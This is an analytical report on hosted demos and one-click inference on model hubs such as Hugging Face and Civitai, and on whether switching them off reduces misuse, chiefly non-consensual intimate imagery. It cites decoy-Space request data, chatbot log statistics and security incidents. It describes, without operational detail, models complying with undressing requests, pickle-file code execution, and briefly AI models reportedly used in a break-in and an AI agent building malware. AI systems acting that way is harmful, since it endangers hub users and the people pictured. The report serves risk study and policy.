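# Hosted demos and one-click inference on AI model hubs: their risks, and whether switching them off helps

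## What is a hosted demo, and how does it differ from a download?

A model hub is a website where users publish AI models for others to download and, often, to run on the site. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts millions of models and small applications for text, images, speech and other data. Civitai, a smaller hub, developed around image generation. Most people who publish on either site adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Some use a LoRA, a small add-on file that steers an image or text model towards a style, a subject or a particular person.

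People who share a model on a hub mainly upload a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. To get a sentence or a picture out of the weights, someone has to load the file into suitable software, on a computer with enough memory, and run an input through it. This step is called inference. A person who downloads the weights runs inference on their own machine or a rented one, and can alter the model first. With hosted inference, a visitor sends an input over the internet to a model running on someone else's computers and gets an output back, without ever receiving the file. A hosted demo is a web page that lets people do this without installing anything or writing code.

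A hub can therefore offer the same model as both a download and a demo. If people start using that model to make, say, sexual images of real people without their consent, the hub can delete the files or remove only the demo. Removing only the demo is milder, and its value depends on what the demo adds to files that anyone can already download. It also depends on who can remove the demo, since different people control different kinds of demo.

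### The widget

On a Hugging Face model page, the demo is a widget with an input box. The browser only sends the input and displays the result, although the widget is described as running the model "in the browser". The model runs on the hardware of an inference provider, a company that answers requests sent through the hub. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* overview lists eighteen providers, including Groq, Together, Replicate and Hugging Face's own service.

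When a visitor types a description of a picture, the widget sends the text to Hugging Face's router, which passes it to a provider that serves the model. The visitor can rank the providers. By default, according to Hugging Face's *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?*, their order follows the number of requests the hub sent to each over the previous seven days. The provider runs the model, returns the picture by the same route and reports the cost, which Hugging Face charges to the visitor's account without a markup.

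That cost is small. In the worked example in Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing*, a ten-second run of FLUX.1-dev, an image model, costs $0.0012, so the $0.10 of credit that free accounts get each month would cover about eighty pictures. This is a rough estimate, because providers set their own prices and the example uses the rates of Hugging Face's own service, which has mostly handled lighter work on ordinary processors since July 2025. Visitors who use up the credit can buy more.

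When a request takes this route, the model's author receives neither the prompt nor the picture. Hugging Face relays both. According to Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance*, the company stores neither, and the debugging logs it keeps for up to 30 days contain no user data. The provider has to process the prompt to answer it, and what it keeps afterwards depends on its own policy.

### Who can turn a widget off

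Hugging Face ran the widgets through a service then called the Inference API, and authors could once turn off a model's widget by adding the line "inference: false" to the metadata at the top of its description. In *metadata++*, a discussion opened by Ezi, a user asked about deactivating the widget and got that line in reply. Visitors to a model with that line saw a notice that the Inference API had been turned off. In the forum thread *Inference turned off for this model?*, a user who hoped to move work from private servers to Hugging Face complained of seeing the notice on most of the models they needed. Authors' reasons for turning the widget off ranged from safety to a default example that made the model look bad.

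The decision to show a widget on a model's page now starts with the inference provider. According to Hugging Face's *Widgets*, a widget appears when at least one provider serves the model, and providers "autonomously choose and control what models they deploy". To add a model, a provider registers a link between the model's page on the hub and the matching model on its own service. The provider can later delete the link or return it to a testing status that only its own staff can use. The registration procedure doesn't include a step for the model's author to agree.

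A provider can also register a set of tags instead of picking models one at a time. Hugging Face gives the example of connecting every LoRA made for FLUX.1-dev to a single service. If a stranger later uploads a LoRA with the right tags, it becomes runnable without anyone at the provider having looked at it. Hugging Face tests the registered links every six hours, but the tests check whether the service responds, how fast, and in what format.

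It is unclear whether "inference: false" still works, since the current *Widgets* page doesn't mention it. The page describes only minor controls for authors, who can set the task tag, which determines the type of input box, and supply sample inputs and outputs. There is a button for asking providers to serve a model, but none for asking them to stop. An author could perhaps keep a model out by mislabelling it, since a provider can register a model only for a task that fits its tags. But the hub tries to detect the task tag automatically, and mislabelling also makes the model harder for legitimate users to find. Otherwise, an author can write to the provider, invoke the licence or take the files down. An author who is also the provider has more control, and Hugging Face's *Hub API* has a field that marks such cases.

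For anyone worried about misuse, the change has both an advantage and a drawback. Models of supported types used to have a widget unless the author objected, but now a model has one only if a company finds it worth serving. Hugging Face's help page *Inference Providers* puts the number of models with browser inference in the thousands, against millions on the hub, so most models have no widget to switch off. (The billing page gives the figure as "200+ models". The tag method, which adds LoRAs in batches, may explain part of the difference.) Removing a widget cuts off access only through Hugging Face, and the provider can go on selling the same service directly.

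### Spaces and free GPUs

A Space is a small web application that a user publishes on Hugging Face, often to demonstrate a model. The user writes the program and Hugging Face builds and runs it. Anyone can build a Space around public weights that somebody else uploaded. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, a Space can also hold secret keys and make network requests, so its code may forward the visitor's prompt to a model running elsewhere.

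In a Space, the visitor's text goes to a function that the Space's author wrote. In the sample code in Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU*, that function has a single line, which passes the prompt to an image model and returns the images. The author could easily add a line to refuse certain requests or save every prompt. Visitors who can read code can check for such additions on a public Space, but not on a "protected" Space, a paid option that keeps the source private while leaving the application open to everyone.

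The owner can pause a Space or make it private at any time. The demo may still be available elsewhere, because other users can duplicate a public Space into their own accounts, and a copy does not stop when the original does. The copy includes the Space's code but not its secret keys.

Cost has limited this kind of demo more than rules have. Image and language models usually need a graphics processor (GPU), and Hugging Face charges the Space's owner from $0.40 an hour for a small one to $23.50 an hour for a machine with eight large ones. Running even the cheapest for thirty days costs $288, which is a lot for a hobbyist to spend on a demo for other people.

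ZeroGPU removes most of that cost. Hugging Face provides a free pool of GPUs that many Spaces share. A Space requests a GPU when a visitor presses the button and releases it when the function finishes, by default within sixty seconds. A free account with a verified email address and more than thirty days of history can host two such Spaces, and a paying individual can host ten. Each day, visitors can use two minutes of GPU time without an account, five with a free account, and forty with a PRO subscription, with more for sale at $1 per ten minutes.

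With two minutes of GPU time a day, a person can make a dozen pictures at ten seconds each, using 48 GB of GPU memory, without giving the site an email address or a payment card. Of the demos described here, this one requires the least from its users.

### Civitai's generator

Civitai runs an image generator on its site. The generator uses a system that the company calls an orchestrator, which is also open to outside developers. A visitor picks a base model, optionally adds LoRAs and sets the strength of each, and writes a prompt. The orchestrator turns the request into jobs, and several suppliers compete to claim each one. Civitai's *Introduction* to the system names Fal, Google, ByteDance and Civitai's own machines among these suppliers.

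Visitors choose far more here than they do with a widget. They can use files by several authors to make a single picture, in a combination that none of those authors tried. The files don't all have to come from Civitai, since the identifiers in its developer documentation can also point to models stored on Hugging Face.

The visitor pays in Buzz, a site currency that people buy or earn through activity on Civitai. According to Civitai's *Submitting Work*, only one of the three kinds of Buzz, a purchased kind, can pay for sexual or other mature images. If a request paid for with another kind produces such an image, Civitai can withhold it until the visitor switches currency. To do that, Civitai must classify the images its generator produces. It also moderates inputs and can return a request marked as blocked. Civitai therefore checks both requests and the resulting images, which Hugging Face's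 router does not do.

Suppliers can also restrict what a hosted generator produces. When OctoML did the computing for Civitai, it put its own filter on every image it generated, and users learned of this from a "Blocked by OctoML" error, as reported in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The developer of a base model also has some control through its terms of use. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, banned sexually explicit uses from 31 July 2025, and Civitai removed Stability's core models from its generator a day earlier, as it announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

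Creators decide whether their models run in Civitai's generator, and Civitai encourages them to allow it by giving them a share of the Buzz that users spend there. Since February 2025, some creators can also upload a model that runs on the site but that nobody can download. This option, announced in Civitai's *Introducing Usage Control* (2025), was at first limited to top-tier subscribers.

| | Widget | Space | Civitai generator | Download |
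|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code? | Hugging Face and the provider | The Space's author | Civitai and its suppliers | The user, or the maker of the software they install |
| Who chose the model? | The provider decides what to serve; the visitor picks from that | The Space's author | The visitor, often combining several files | The user |
| Who pays for computing? | The visitor, after a small monthly credit | The Space's author, or Hugging Face under ZeroGPU | The visitor, in Buzz | The user |
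| Who can see the input? | The provider; Hugging Face relays it without storing it | The Space's author, if the code records it | Civitai and the supplier that takes the job | The user |
| Who can switch it off? | The provider or Hugging Face; the author's old switch is in doubt | The Space's author or Hugging Face, though copies may survive | Civitai or the model's creator; a supplier can refuse jobs | Nobody, once a user has the file |

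### Release and access

Much of the writing on open models treats publication as a single decision about how much to release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from most closed to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. Hosted access is towards the closed end. The user can do little beyond entering inputs and reading outputs, and the operator can monitor use and revoke access. Downloadable weights are hard to track, and anyone who has them can remove safety controls such as content filters. A model can move between levels quickly. In one of Solaiman's examples, Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

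On this scale, a demo is the cautious choice, which a developer offers instead of the model file. Hubs usually offer a demo in addition to the file, and the scale is little help in describing that case, because a model with downloadable weights counts as downloadable whether or not it also has a demo.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a component of a system is available, from access, meaning whether people can use it in practice. The paper divides access into three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run the model. Technical usability covers the skill needed, and so includes interfaces. Utility covers what the system is useful for once it runs, including which languages and kinds of media it handles.

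The cost of hardware alone can put a public model out of reach. Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, is free to download, but running it takes at least eight GPUs at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total, by the paper's estimate. Most image models on the hubs are far smaller, and running them after download is more a matter of skill.

A hosted demo changes access to a model without changing its release. It lowers the resourcing barrier, since somebody else owns the GPU, and the usability barrier, since the visitor only has to type. It usually offers less utility than the downloaded file because visitors cannot retrain the model or remove a filter, though Civitai's generator restores some flexibility by letting them stack LoRAs. Solaiman and colleagues consider the lower barriers both a benefit and a risk, because an interface that lets a doctor or a teacher use a model also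 lets a malicious person with few technical skills use it. They list free computing credits, with ZeroGPU as one example, among the things such a person can misuse. Two of the paper's seven authors, Solaiman and Yacine Jernite, were Hugging Face employees when they wrote it, so their warning covers their own employer's product. Their framework identifies which barriers a demo lowers but leaves open the empirical question of how much misuse results.

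In principle, someone can monitor requests to a hosted model for abuse, but not requests to a downloaded copy. Hubs differ in how much they use this ability. Civitai checks inputs and outputs, Hugging Face's router keeps no record of either, and monitoring in a Space depends on the person who wrote it. Switching off a demo therefore reduces what a hub can see of misuse only if someone was monitoring that demo.

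Nearly all hub models can still be downloaded after their demo is switched off, so a determined user can run them from the files. The exceptions are models whose creators use Civitai's Usage Control to restrict them to the site's generator. Switching off the demo for one of these models withdraws it entirely, because users have no other way to access it.

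## Which harms come from the demo and not from the files?

The harm from a model's demo is the extra harm that occurs when people can run the model in a browser as well as download its files from a hub, compared with when they can only download the files and the rest of the internet is unchanged. Harm that would happen in both cases does not come from the demo, however bad it is.

That difference is a marginal risk, meaning the harm something adds to what would happen without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this idea to ask how much models with downloadable weights raise the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their method also allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so we can treat the files as the baseline and the demo as the addition.

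They break the assessment into six steps and apply them to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a person, real or generated, made or shared without their consent. The table compares their answers for the weights with the corresponding answers for a demo.

| Step | Open weights, from Kapoor and colleagues | Demo of a model whose files are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups who make sexual images of people they know or of public figures | The same people, but mainly those who lack the skill or hardware to run a model |
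| Existing risk | Photo editors, face-swapping software, and a Telegram bot that produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women | All of these, plus the downloadable model |
| Existing defences | Social media platforms that remove images; a non-profit that coordinates takedowns | The same, plus the difficulty of running the files |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Documented incidents; models tuned to produce sexual images of specific people | Some records of what people request, but little on what they would do without the demo |
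| Ease of defence | Poor, since many image models run on an iPhone or MacBook | Better, since the host can filter requests or stop the demo |
| Uncertainty | How far misuse moves to small, anonymous or encrypted platforms | How many users would install the model, go elsewhere or give up |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk from the weights is considerable and that plausible defences seem hard. The demo is easier to defend, but there is less evidence of its marginal risk. Weak evidence is common in this field. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps of their risk framework and found that only one completed them all.

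Suppose 1,000 people use a demo to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and the hub then switches the demo off. Fifty install the model, 700 find another website and 250 give up. The demo's marginal harm is roughly what those 250 people would have done with it. Counting all the abusive requests would overstate that harm about fourfold.

Kapoor and colleagues count only intentional misuse. A demo can also harm people through accidents, leaks and attacks on the computers that run it, so the comparison has to include those.

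### Capability and use

The argument that demos carry a risk of their own assumes that some people would misuse a model through a demo but would not install one themselves. If the demo closed, some of them would find nothing as convenient and would give up. The argument also assumes that the demo's operator lets much of the misuse through, since a demo that refused every abusive request would add none.

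Some people who misuse a demo almost certainly couldn't run the model themselves, because that takes skill and hardware. It is much less certain that they give up when the demo closes, because that depends on what else they can use, including other copies of the demo and commercial apps that undress people in photographs.

The strongest objection is that the demo adds nothing, because the files already contain the whole capability. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, quote a user who disapproved when Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, and who wrote that "A model is a tool." On this view, a hub that leaves the weights up has already provided the tool, and the demo only makes it easier to use.

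A demo saves people the trouble of running the model themselves, which can change how many people use it and what they use it for. The amount of harm depends on both, even though the demo can't make the model do anything that its files can't.

The objection is also a stronger argument against deleting files than against switching off a demo. Gorwa and Veale mention research on detecting toxic speech as a legitimate use for a hateful model. A researcher doing that work can usually use the files without the demo.

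### People who would not install the model

Misuse by people without technical skills is probably the largest harm from the demo itself, and the hardest to measure. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) set up image-editing Spaces and found that most of the requests submitted were sexual. The researchers deliberately collected nothing about users beyond their submissions, so the study can't show how many would have installed a model without a demo.

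Even limited access to a demo can enable non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A free daily allowance of GPU time is too small to mass-produce pictures, but a single picture is enough to humiliate a classmate. Solaiman and colleagues cite deepfake apps that put a simple interface on an image model and have been used by and against minors. A teenager acting on impulse may well not spend an evening installing software, but may have a dozen other websites to try, in which case this demo adds little.

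Under ZeroGPU the hub pays for the hardware, which makes misuse cheaper, and the hub's search engine helps people find the demos. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that a simple search for Spaces tagged "not safe for work" returned tools for undressing people, running on Hugging Face's own hardware. They also tested the top nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that the site's default ranking placed highest. They gave each model one plain request, without any jailbreaking, to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the nine complied.

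The subsidy and the ranking lead more people to misuse the demo, so counting them as further harms would be double counting. They still deserve separate attention, because a hub could stop paying for a demo, or stop recommending it, without taking it down. Switching off Spaces would also leave part of the discovery problem in place. Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts on Hugging Face that rate undressing services on quality and cost, and those posts would stay up.

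### What visitors see and what they give away

Demos can expose people to harmful output they weren't looking for. Gorwa and Veale describe a graduate student who tried GPT-4chan's demo with harmless tweets and got a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in reply. If only the files were available, few people would see such output by accident, because someone who takes the trouble to install a model generally knows what it is. This harm comes almost entirely from the demo, but it is usually small, and a clear warning above the input box would prevent much of it.

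Many models produce false output whether or not they are hosted, but a demo gives visitors fewer ways to see why. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide extra layers, such as a content filter, and that the operator can change the underlying model without notice. Visitors may then attribute abilities or faults to the model that actually come from a hidden layer or a different model.

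Visitors also hand over whatever they type or upload, and in a Space it goes to an author they have probably never heard of. Bouchaud and Semenzin showed how easy it is to collect this material with Spaces that saved what visitors submitted and returned only an error message. The researchers kept no account names or IP addresses and told visitors not to submit personal information, but a dishonest operator would have no reason to take these precautions.

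Demos also put people other than the visitor at risk. If someone uploads a photograph of a colleague to make a nude image of her, a stranger may now hold a copy of the photograph and a description of what the visitor wanted, and she has no way of knowing. She would still have been a victim if the visitor had used a local model, but there would have been one fewer copy. The demo can therefore add to the harm even when the visitor would have made the image anyway.

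Even an honest operator can leak data through software flaws. Many Spaces use Gradio, Hugging Face's toolkit for building web interfaces to models. *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a flaw that let an attacker redirect visitors' traffic and steal uploaded files or chatbot conversations. According to OSV's *Gradio allows users to access arbitrary files*, an earlier flaw let visitors to a public Gradio demo read files on the machine hosting it. The maintainers fixed it in version 4.19.2 and knew of no attacks using it. Rapid7, another security company, lists a more recent flaw in versions before 6.15.0 that let whoever controlled one Space interfere with other people's sessions on other Spaces.

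Publishing a demo can also expose the publisher's secret keys, which someone who only uploads weights doesn't need to store. In 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that an outsider might have obtained some of the keys stored in Spaces, SC Media reported. The company revoked the exposed access tokens, emailed the affected users and introduced a key management service.

### Attacks on shared servers

A host that runs a stranger's model has to load its file, which may contain program code. The pickle format, long common for models built with the PyTorch library, can hold instructions that run as soon as the host loads the file.

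In 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company, tested Hugging Face's widgets, which then ran on the hub's own servers. Its researchers altered a copy of GPT-2, an old language model, so that loading it would run their own code. When they uploaded the copy and sent it a request, Hugging Face's server loaded the file and ran the code. This let the researchers reach credentials that could have given them access to other customers' models. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones, but it would still run them.

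Wiz found a separate weakness in the system that builds Spaces. An attacker could have used it to overwrite other customers' applications in a shared store.

Both attacks require the hub to run what people upload. If the hub only stored the files for download, the malicious model would not harm the hub or its other customers. Of all the harms in this report, this one depends most clearly on the hub running the model, and its victims may never have used the malicious model or heard of it.

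Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all issues related to the exploit and had strengthened and further separated the parts of its system where models run. It continued to accept pickle files because so many people use them, while promoting Safetensors, a safer format it developed. In 2025 the malware-analysis service VirusTotal announced a collaboration with Hugging Face to study threats hidden in AI models. Hugging Face has also moved most widget traffic to outside inference providers, which should move much of the exposure to them, but Spaces still run strangers' code on Hugging Face's machines.

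Switching off demos would not have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Fortune (2026) attributed to OpenAI's models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack came in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes datasets. Hugging Face closed that route, rebuilt the compromised machines, and found no evidence of tampering with public models or Spaces. Any hub that processes uploads has some of this risk, even without demos.

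A demo can make trying a model safer for the visitor. People who download a malicious model may run its code on their own computers. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), in November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face whose files were a program for stealing credentials. Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories involved on the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. When someone tries an unfamiliar model through a hosted page, any malicious code runs on the host's computers instead, and the host should be better prepared for it.

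### Harms that depend on the files

Some of the most serious worries about open models have little to do with demos. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards, or to fine-tune it in private by training it further on chosen examples, needs the weights. Removing the demo from the model's page hardly hinders that person.

The same goes for skilled people working on a large scale. Gorwa and Veale say that someone could connect a generative model to automated systems that spread its output, from spam to child abuse imagery, across the internet. A web page with a daily quota is a poor tool for that compared with a model on one's own machine, which has no quota. Solaiman and colleagues warn that fast local generation lets malicious users produce more harmful content. A spam network's operator could pay an inference provider, but could equally rent a GPU and run the files there.

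One important kind of harm involves both the files and the demo. Suppose a skilled user fine-tunes an image model to produce sexual pictures of a particular woman, which requires the files, and uploads the result. Kapoor and colleagues observe that once such a model is public, people without expertise can make these images far more easily than they could in a photo editor. A demo would let people who can't download the model make them too. Removing only the demo would stop that group, but anyone able to download the model could still make sexual images of the woman. Kapoor and colleagues consider a crackdown on the distribution of models tailored to this purpose both feasible and warranted.

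### What a host can see and stop

Hosting can also help limit harm. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between running open models on one's own machine, on a general cloud service, and on a platform that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer sees none of this use. But a specialised host knows which models its customers are running, so the developer may be able to arrange monitoring or moderation with it. The developer loses that option when a user moves to a private computer.

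Closing a demo therefore has a drawback even when it reduces misuse overall. In the invented example, the fifty people who install the model now work without a quota or a filter, and no one can cut off their access. If each of them made many more images than before, the extra images could offset part of the reduction from the 250 people who gave up.

Few demo authors on Hugging Face check what users submit or what their demos produce. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to a hundred of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model review the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. The review covered only the Space's own code, so it would have missed refusals built into the model. Even so, most of these demos seem to bring in more users with little added supervision.

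Outsiders can also test a hosted demo, even if its author does nothing. AI Forensics reported in August on its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), that it had built a prototype to check automatically whether an app can generate NCII. It tested Hugging Face Spaces with the prototype and found some that could. A hub could run such a test on every new Space, but not on the copies of a model that people keep on their own computers.

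The logs a host keeps to catch abusers also contain other people's prompts and photographs, which creates the same opportunity for leaks and snooping that a dishonest operator exploits. Checking each image as it passes through and then discarding it avoids most of this risk, but leaves less evidence for an investigation.

### What would be lost

The same comparison applies to benefits. If a hub offers only the files, people who have suitable hardware and know how to use it lose little more than convenience, but everyone else may be unable to use the model. Solaiman and colleagues say that free computing credits help researchers and developers with few resources. With a demo, a teacher can show a class how an image model responds to different descriptions without installing anything on school computers.

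Demos also let more people look for faults. Kapoor and colleagues value open weights partly because outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine them, and note that people from marginalised groups have often spotted harms that developers missed. Many of those people will never load the weights themselves. The student who got slurs from GPT-4chan's demo was in effect auditing it, and needed only four attempts to show what was wrong. AI Forensics' automated test also works on apps that someone else is already running.

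Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk, and the files-only comparison doesn't provide one. It still helps to consider different kinds of demo separately. A demo of a translation model offers wide access with little opportunity for abuse, while switching off a demo that only undresses people in photographs would sacrifice no comparable benefit. General image editors are harder to judge, because people can use the same page to restore a family photograph or undress a stranger. For some research, a demo can't replace the files, because studying how a model works internally requires the weights, and an auditor who sees only a web page can't be sure which model is behind it.

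## What do people ask hosted demos to do?

The harm an image-editing demo does and what people would lose if it closed both depend on how many of its visitors want something abusive. Bouchaud and Semenzin found no existing collection of Hugging Face users' requests, so they used decoys to create one.

### A week of decoy Spaces

The decoys were Spaces that looked like ordinary image editors but returned only an error message. They did not advertise nudity, and their notice about personal information also told visitors not to submit material they had no rights to.

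In one week, the Spaces logged 1,081 unique submissions in 33 languages. To limit their own exposure to the material, the researchers had Google's Gemma 4, which handles images and text, sort the submissions into categories. They checked some of its labels by hand. They report percentages of several different totals, which the table converts into approximate counts.

| Kind of request | Share reported | Approximate number |
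|---|---|---|
| All submissions | | 1,081 |
| Ordinary edits | The remaining 27% | 292 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Sexual, and seeking to undress or otherwise sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Sexual, and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Concerning a recognisable person | 3.6% of all | 39 |

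About 61% of submissions were therefore attempts to sexualise someone in a picture. About one submission in twenty was a sexual request targeting a minor, and a model that carried it out would have produced child sexual abuse material. The ordinary edits included removing backgrounds and restoring old pictures.

Bouchaud and Semenzin concluded that most of the targets were ordinary people, because recognisable people featured so rarely. Gemma may well have missed some minor celebrities, but the conclusion would be wrong only if it had missed hundreds. The 3.6% is a share of all requests, so some of the 39 may not have been sexual.

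Two days after the study came out, Senator Margaret Hassan repeated its main figures in a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making NCII and how many it had removed, but not how often people used them for that purpose. That information would be more useful than a second week of decoys. Hugging Face runs the Spaces, so it could presumably count how often visitors use each one. It would have more trouble finding out what they asked for, because each Space's author decides whether to keep the prompts.

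### Requests, people and victims

The decoys are good evidence of what visitors wanted. In a survey, people might lie about making nude pictures of others, but these visitors had no reason to think anyone was studying them. Bouchaud and Semenzin think it highly likely that the visitors believed the tool worked, since Hugging Face has so many image editors that do. A few may have been curious about whether the Space would refuse, but that seems unlikely to explain hundreds of requests.

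It is much less clear how many people made the requests, because the log doesn't identify anyone. The 789 sexual requests could have come from 700 people or from 70. Visitors saw an error message, and people who get an error often reword the request or try another picture. Removing duplicates may not catch those attempts. Retrying a decoy also probably used little of a visitor's daily GPU allowance, since it wasn't making a picture.

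If everyone with a sexual request made three slightly different attempts and everyone else made one, 47% of the visitors would account for 73% of the requests. Those attempt counts are invented, but some difference in persistence is plausible. Many free tools will remove a background, whereas many mainstream services refuse to undress people, so someone who wants that has more reason to keep trying.

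Random variation matters less. If all 1,081 requests had been independent, it would move the 73% by less than three percentage points either way. Repeated requests from the same people widen that range by an unknown amount.

It is also uncertain how reliable Gemma's labels are, because the study doesn't give an error rate for the subset that the researchers checked. This hardly matters for the main figure, since most requests to undress someone are easy to recognise and a few mistakes among 789 would change little. The figure for minors is less reliable, because it depends on judging ages and the count is small. If Gemma mislabelled 2% of the adults in sexual requests as minors, about 15 of the 53 cases would be mistakes. It could also have labelled some teenagers as adults, which would make 53 too low.

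A request to undress the person in a picture is an attempt at NCII only if the person is real and hasn't consented. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that they don't know how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated. Some visitors may also have uploaded pictures of themselves or of a willing partner. So if the labels are right, the decoys recorded at most 655 attempts of this type. Even if only a quarter of the 655 requests concerned a real person who hadn't agreed, that would be about 160 attempts in a week, or 15% of all submissions, which is still a lot for a page that presents itself as a general photo editor.

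### Is 73% a lower bound?

Bouchaud and Semenzin argue that 73% should be treated as a lower bound, because they didn't market their Spaces as sexual. The sexual share is surely higher on Spaces that openly offer to undress people, so the argument is reasonable for those. It is less convincing for image-editing Spaces in general.

Retries could have pushed the figure up, and so could the fact that the decoys were new and had no reputation. An ordinary user looking for an image editor would probably start with a popular one, while people whose requests had failed elsewhere would be more likely to try an unknown Space. This second effect may be modest, though, because most of the leading image-editing models that the researchers tested would undress a person on request, so people who wanted that had little need to look further.

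Other features could have lowered it. The notice about personal information and rights may have deterred some people who wanted to upload a stranger's photograph. Cautious visitors might also have tried a harmless edit first and left when it failed, so the log would contain only that edit.

These effects work in both directions and nobody has measured them, so 73% is better treated as a rough estimate for little-known image editors than as a minimum. A popular editor could have a lower share of abusive requests and still receive far more of them, because it has more visitors. The figure also can't be applied to Spaces as a whole, because many do things such as transcribing speech or translating text, which offer little scope for sexual images.

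### Chatbots receive a much smaller share

The most useful comparison is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which describes two free chatbots that the researchers ran on the same hub, as Hugging Face Spaces, from April 2023 to May 2024. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the collection and sharing of their conversations. The published log contains 1,039,785 conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses, with about 2.6 million turns, each consisting of a user's message and the chatbot's reply.

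The researchers ran two automatic classifiers over the log to find toxic content, which includes sexual material, insults and threats. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of the users' messages, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12%. At least one tool flagged 10.46%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged, they judged most of the flags correct, so the true share is probably closer to 10% than to 4%.

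Of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual, which is about 5.4% of all messages. By comparison, 73% of the requests to the decoys were sexual. The gap is still wide in the hypothetical example where only 47% of the decoys' visitors wanted something sexual.

The gap in abuse is probably even wider. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of the English conversations and found that help with writing, including creative writing, was by far the largest category, at 61.9%. Much of the sexual material is likely to be fiction about invented characters, which may break a chatbot's rules without harming anybody. Visitors to an image editor, by contrast, supply a picture of a particular person, who may well be real.

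Part of the difference comes from what the two tools can do. People used the chatbots for writing, analysis, coding, mathematics and factual questions, and free access to GPT-4 was attractive to people with an essay or a program to finish. An image editor has fewer everyday uses. The studies also differed in other ways. Satisfied users could return to the chatbots with more ordinary questions, but the decoys had no satisfied users to return. WildChat's visitors also knew that their words might become public, which must have discouraged some of them. By the time of the decoy experiment, two years after WildChat's log ended, more people had probably learned that image editors could undress people in photos.

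WildChat also shows that a few people can account for many requests. Many users pasted exact copies of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to break its rules, that were circulating online. The most common one appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, or about eighteen times each. Visitors to the decoys probably repeated themselves less, because those 211 users had up to a year and a chatbot that often complied. Even so, the 789 requests may have come from fewer than 789 people.

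Other collections of conversations have lower or less comparable figures. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of a million conversations with various language models. The tool flagged 3.08% of users' messages, which is only about sixty messages at about two turns per conversation. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to share, the figure was 0.16%, presumably because people rarely share embarrassing conversations.

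A newer collection, *ShareChat* (2025), covers conversations with five commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. Depending on the detector, 6.8% to 9.7% of the conversations contained toxic messages from the user. These figures count whole conversations, so they aren't directly comparable to WildChat's similar result. A conversation has several chances to set off a detector, so the share of individual messages flagged would normally be lower.

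The WildChat log shows what people ask of a free, anonymous text demo, but another difference limits its use as evidence for or against switching demos off. The models behind its Spaces belonged to OpenAI, and nobody could download them to run at home. If Zhao and colleagues had closed the Spaces, visitors who wanted the same model would have had to go to OpenAI or to another service that used it.

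### Prompts to image generators

Demos that make pictures from text alone probably fall between chatbots and image editors. The visitor can't upload a photograph, and a general model won't produce a likeness of a particular classmate. Civitai's generator is a partial exception, because a visitor can add a LoRA that reproduces someone's face.

We have much weaker evidence about what people type into that generator than we have from the decoys. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn, authorities stepping in*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that requests for deepfakes and responses to them remained available on Civitai after the site extended its ban to all deepfakes of real people in May 2025. Other users responded, so these seem to be public requests for help rather than prompts to the generator. They are evidence of demand, but they don't indicate what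 share of the generator's pictures is abusive.

A leaked database from an image-generation service could fill some of this gap, since it might contain users' prompts. But if the service had promoted itself as a way to make nude pictures, its customers would not be representative of a general hub's visitors. A database that held only finished pictures would also omit every request the service had refused.

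### Downloads of deepfake models

The download counter is the nearest equivalent to a request log for model files. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used it to estimate the popularity of models that generate pictures of real people. They found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", a label uploaders often gave such models. Users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times between Civitai's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four-fifths of the models were tagged as LoRAs.

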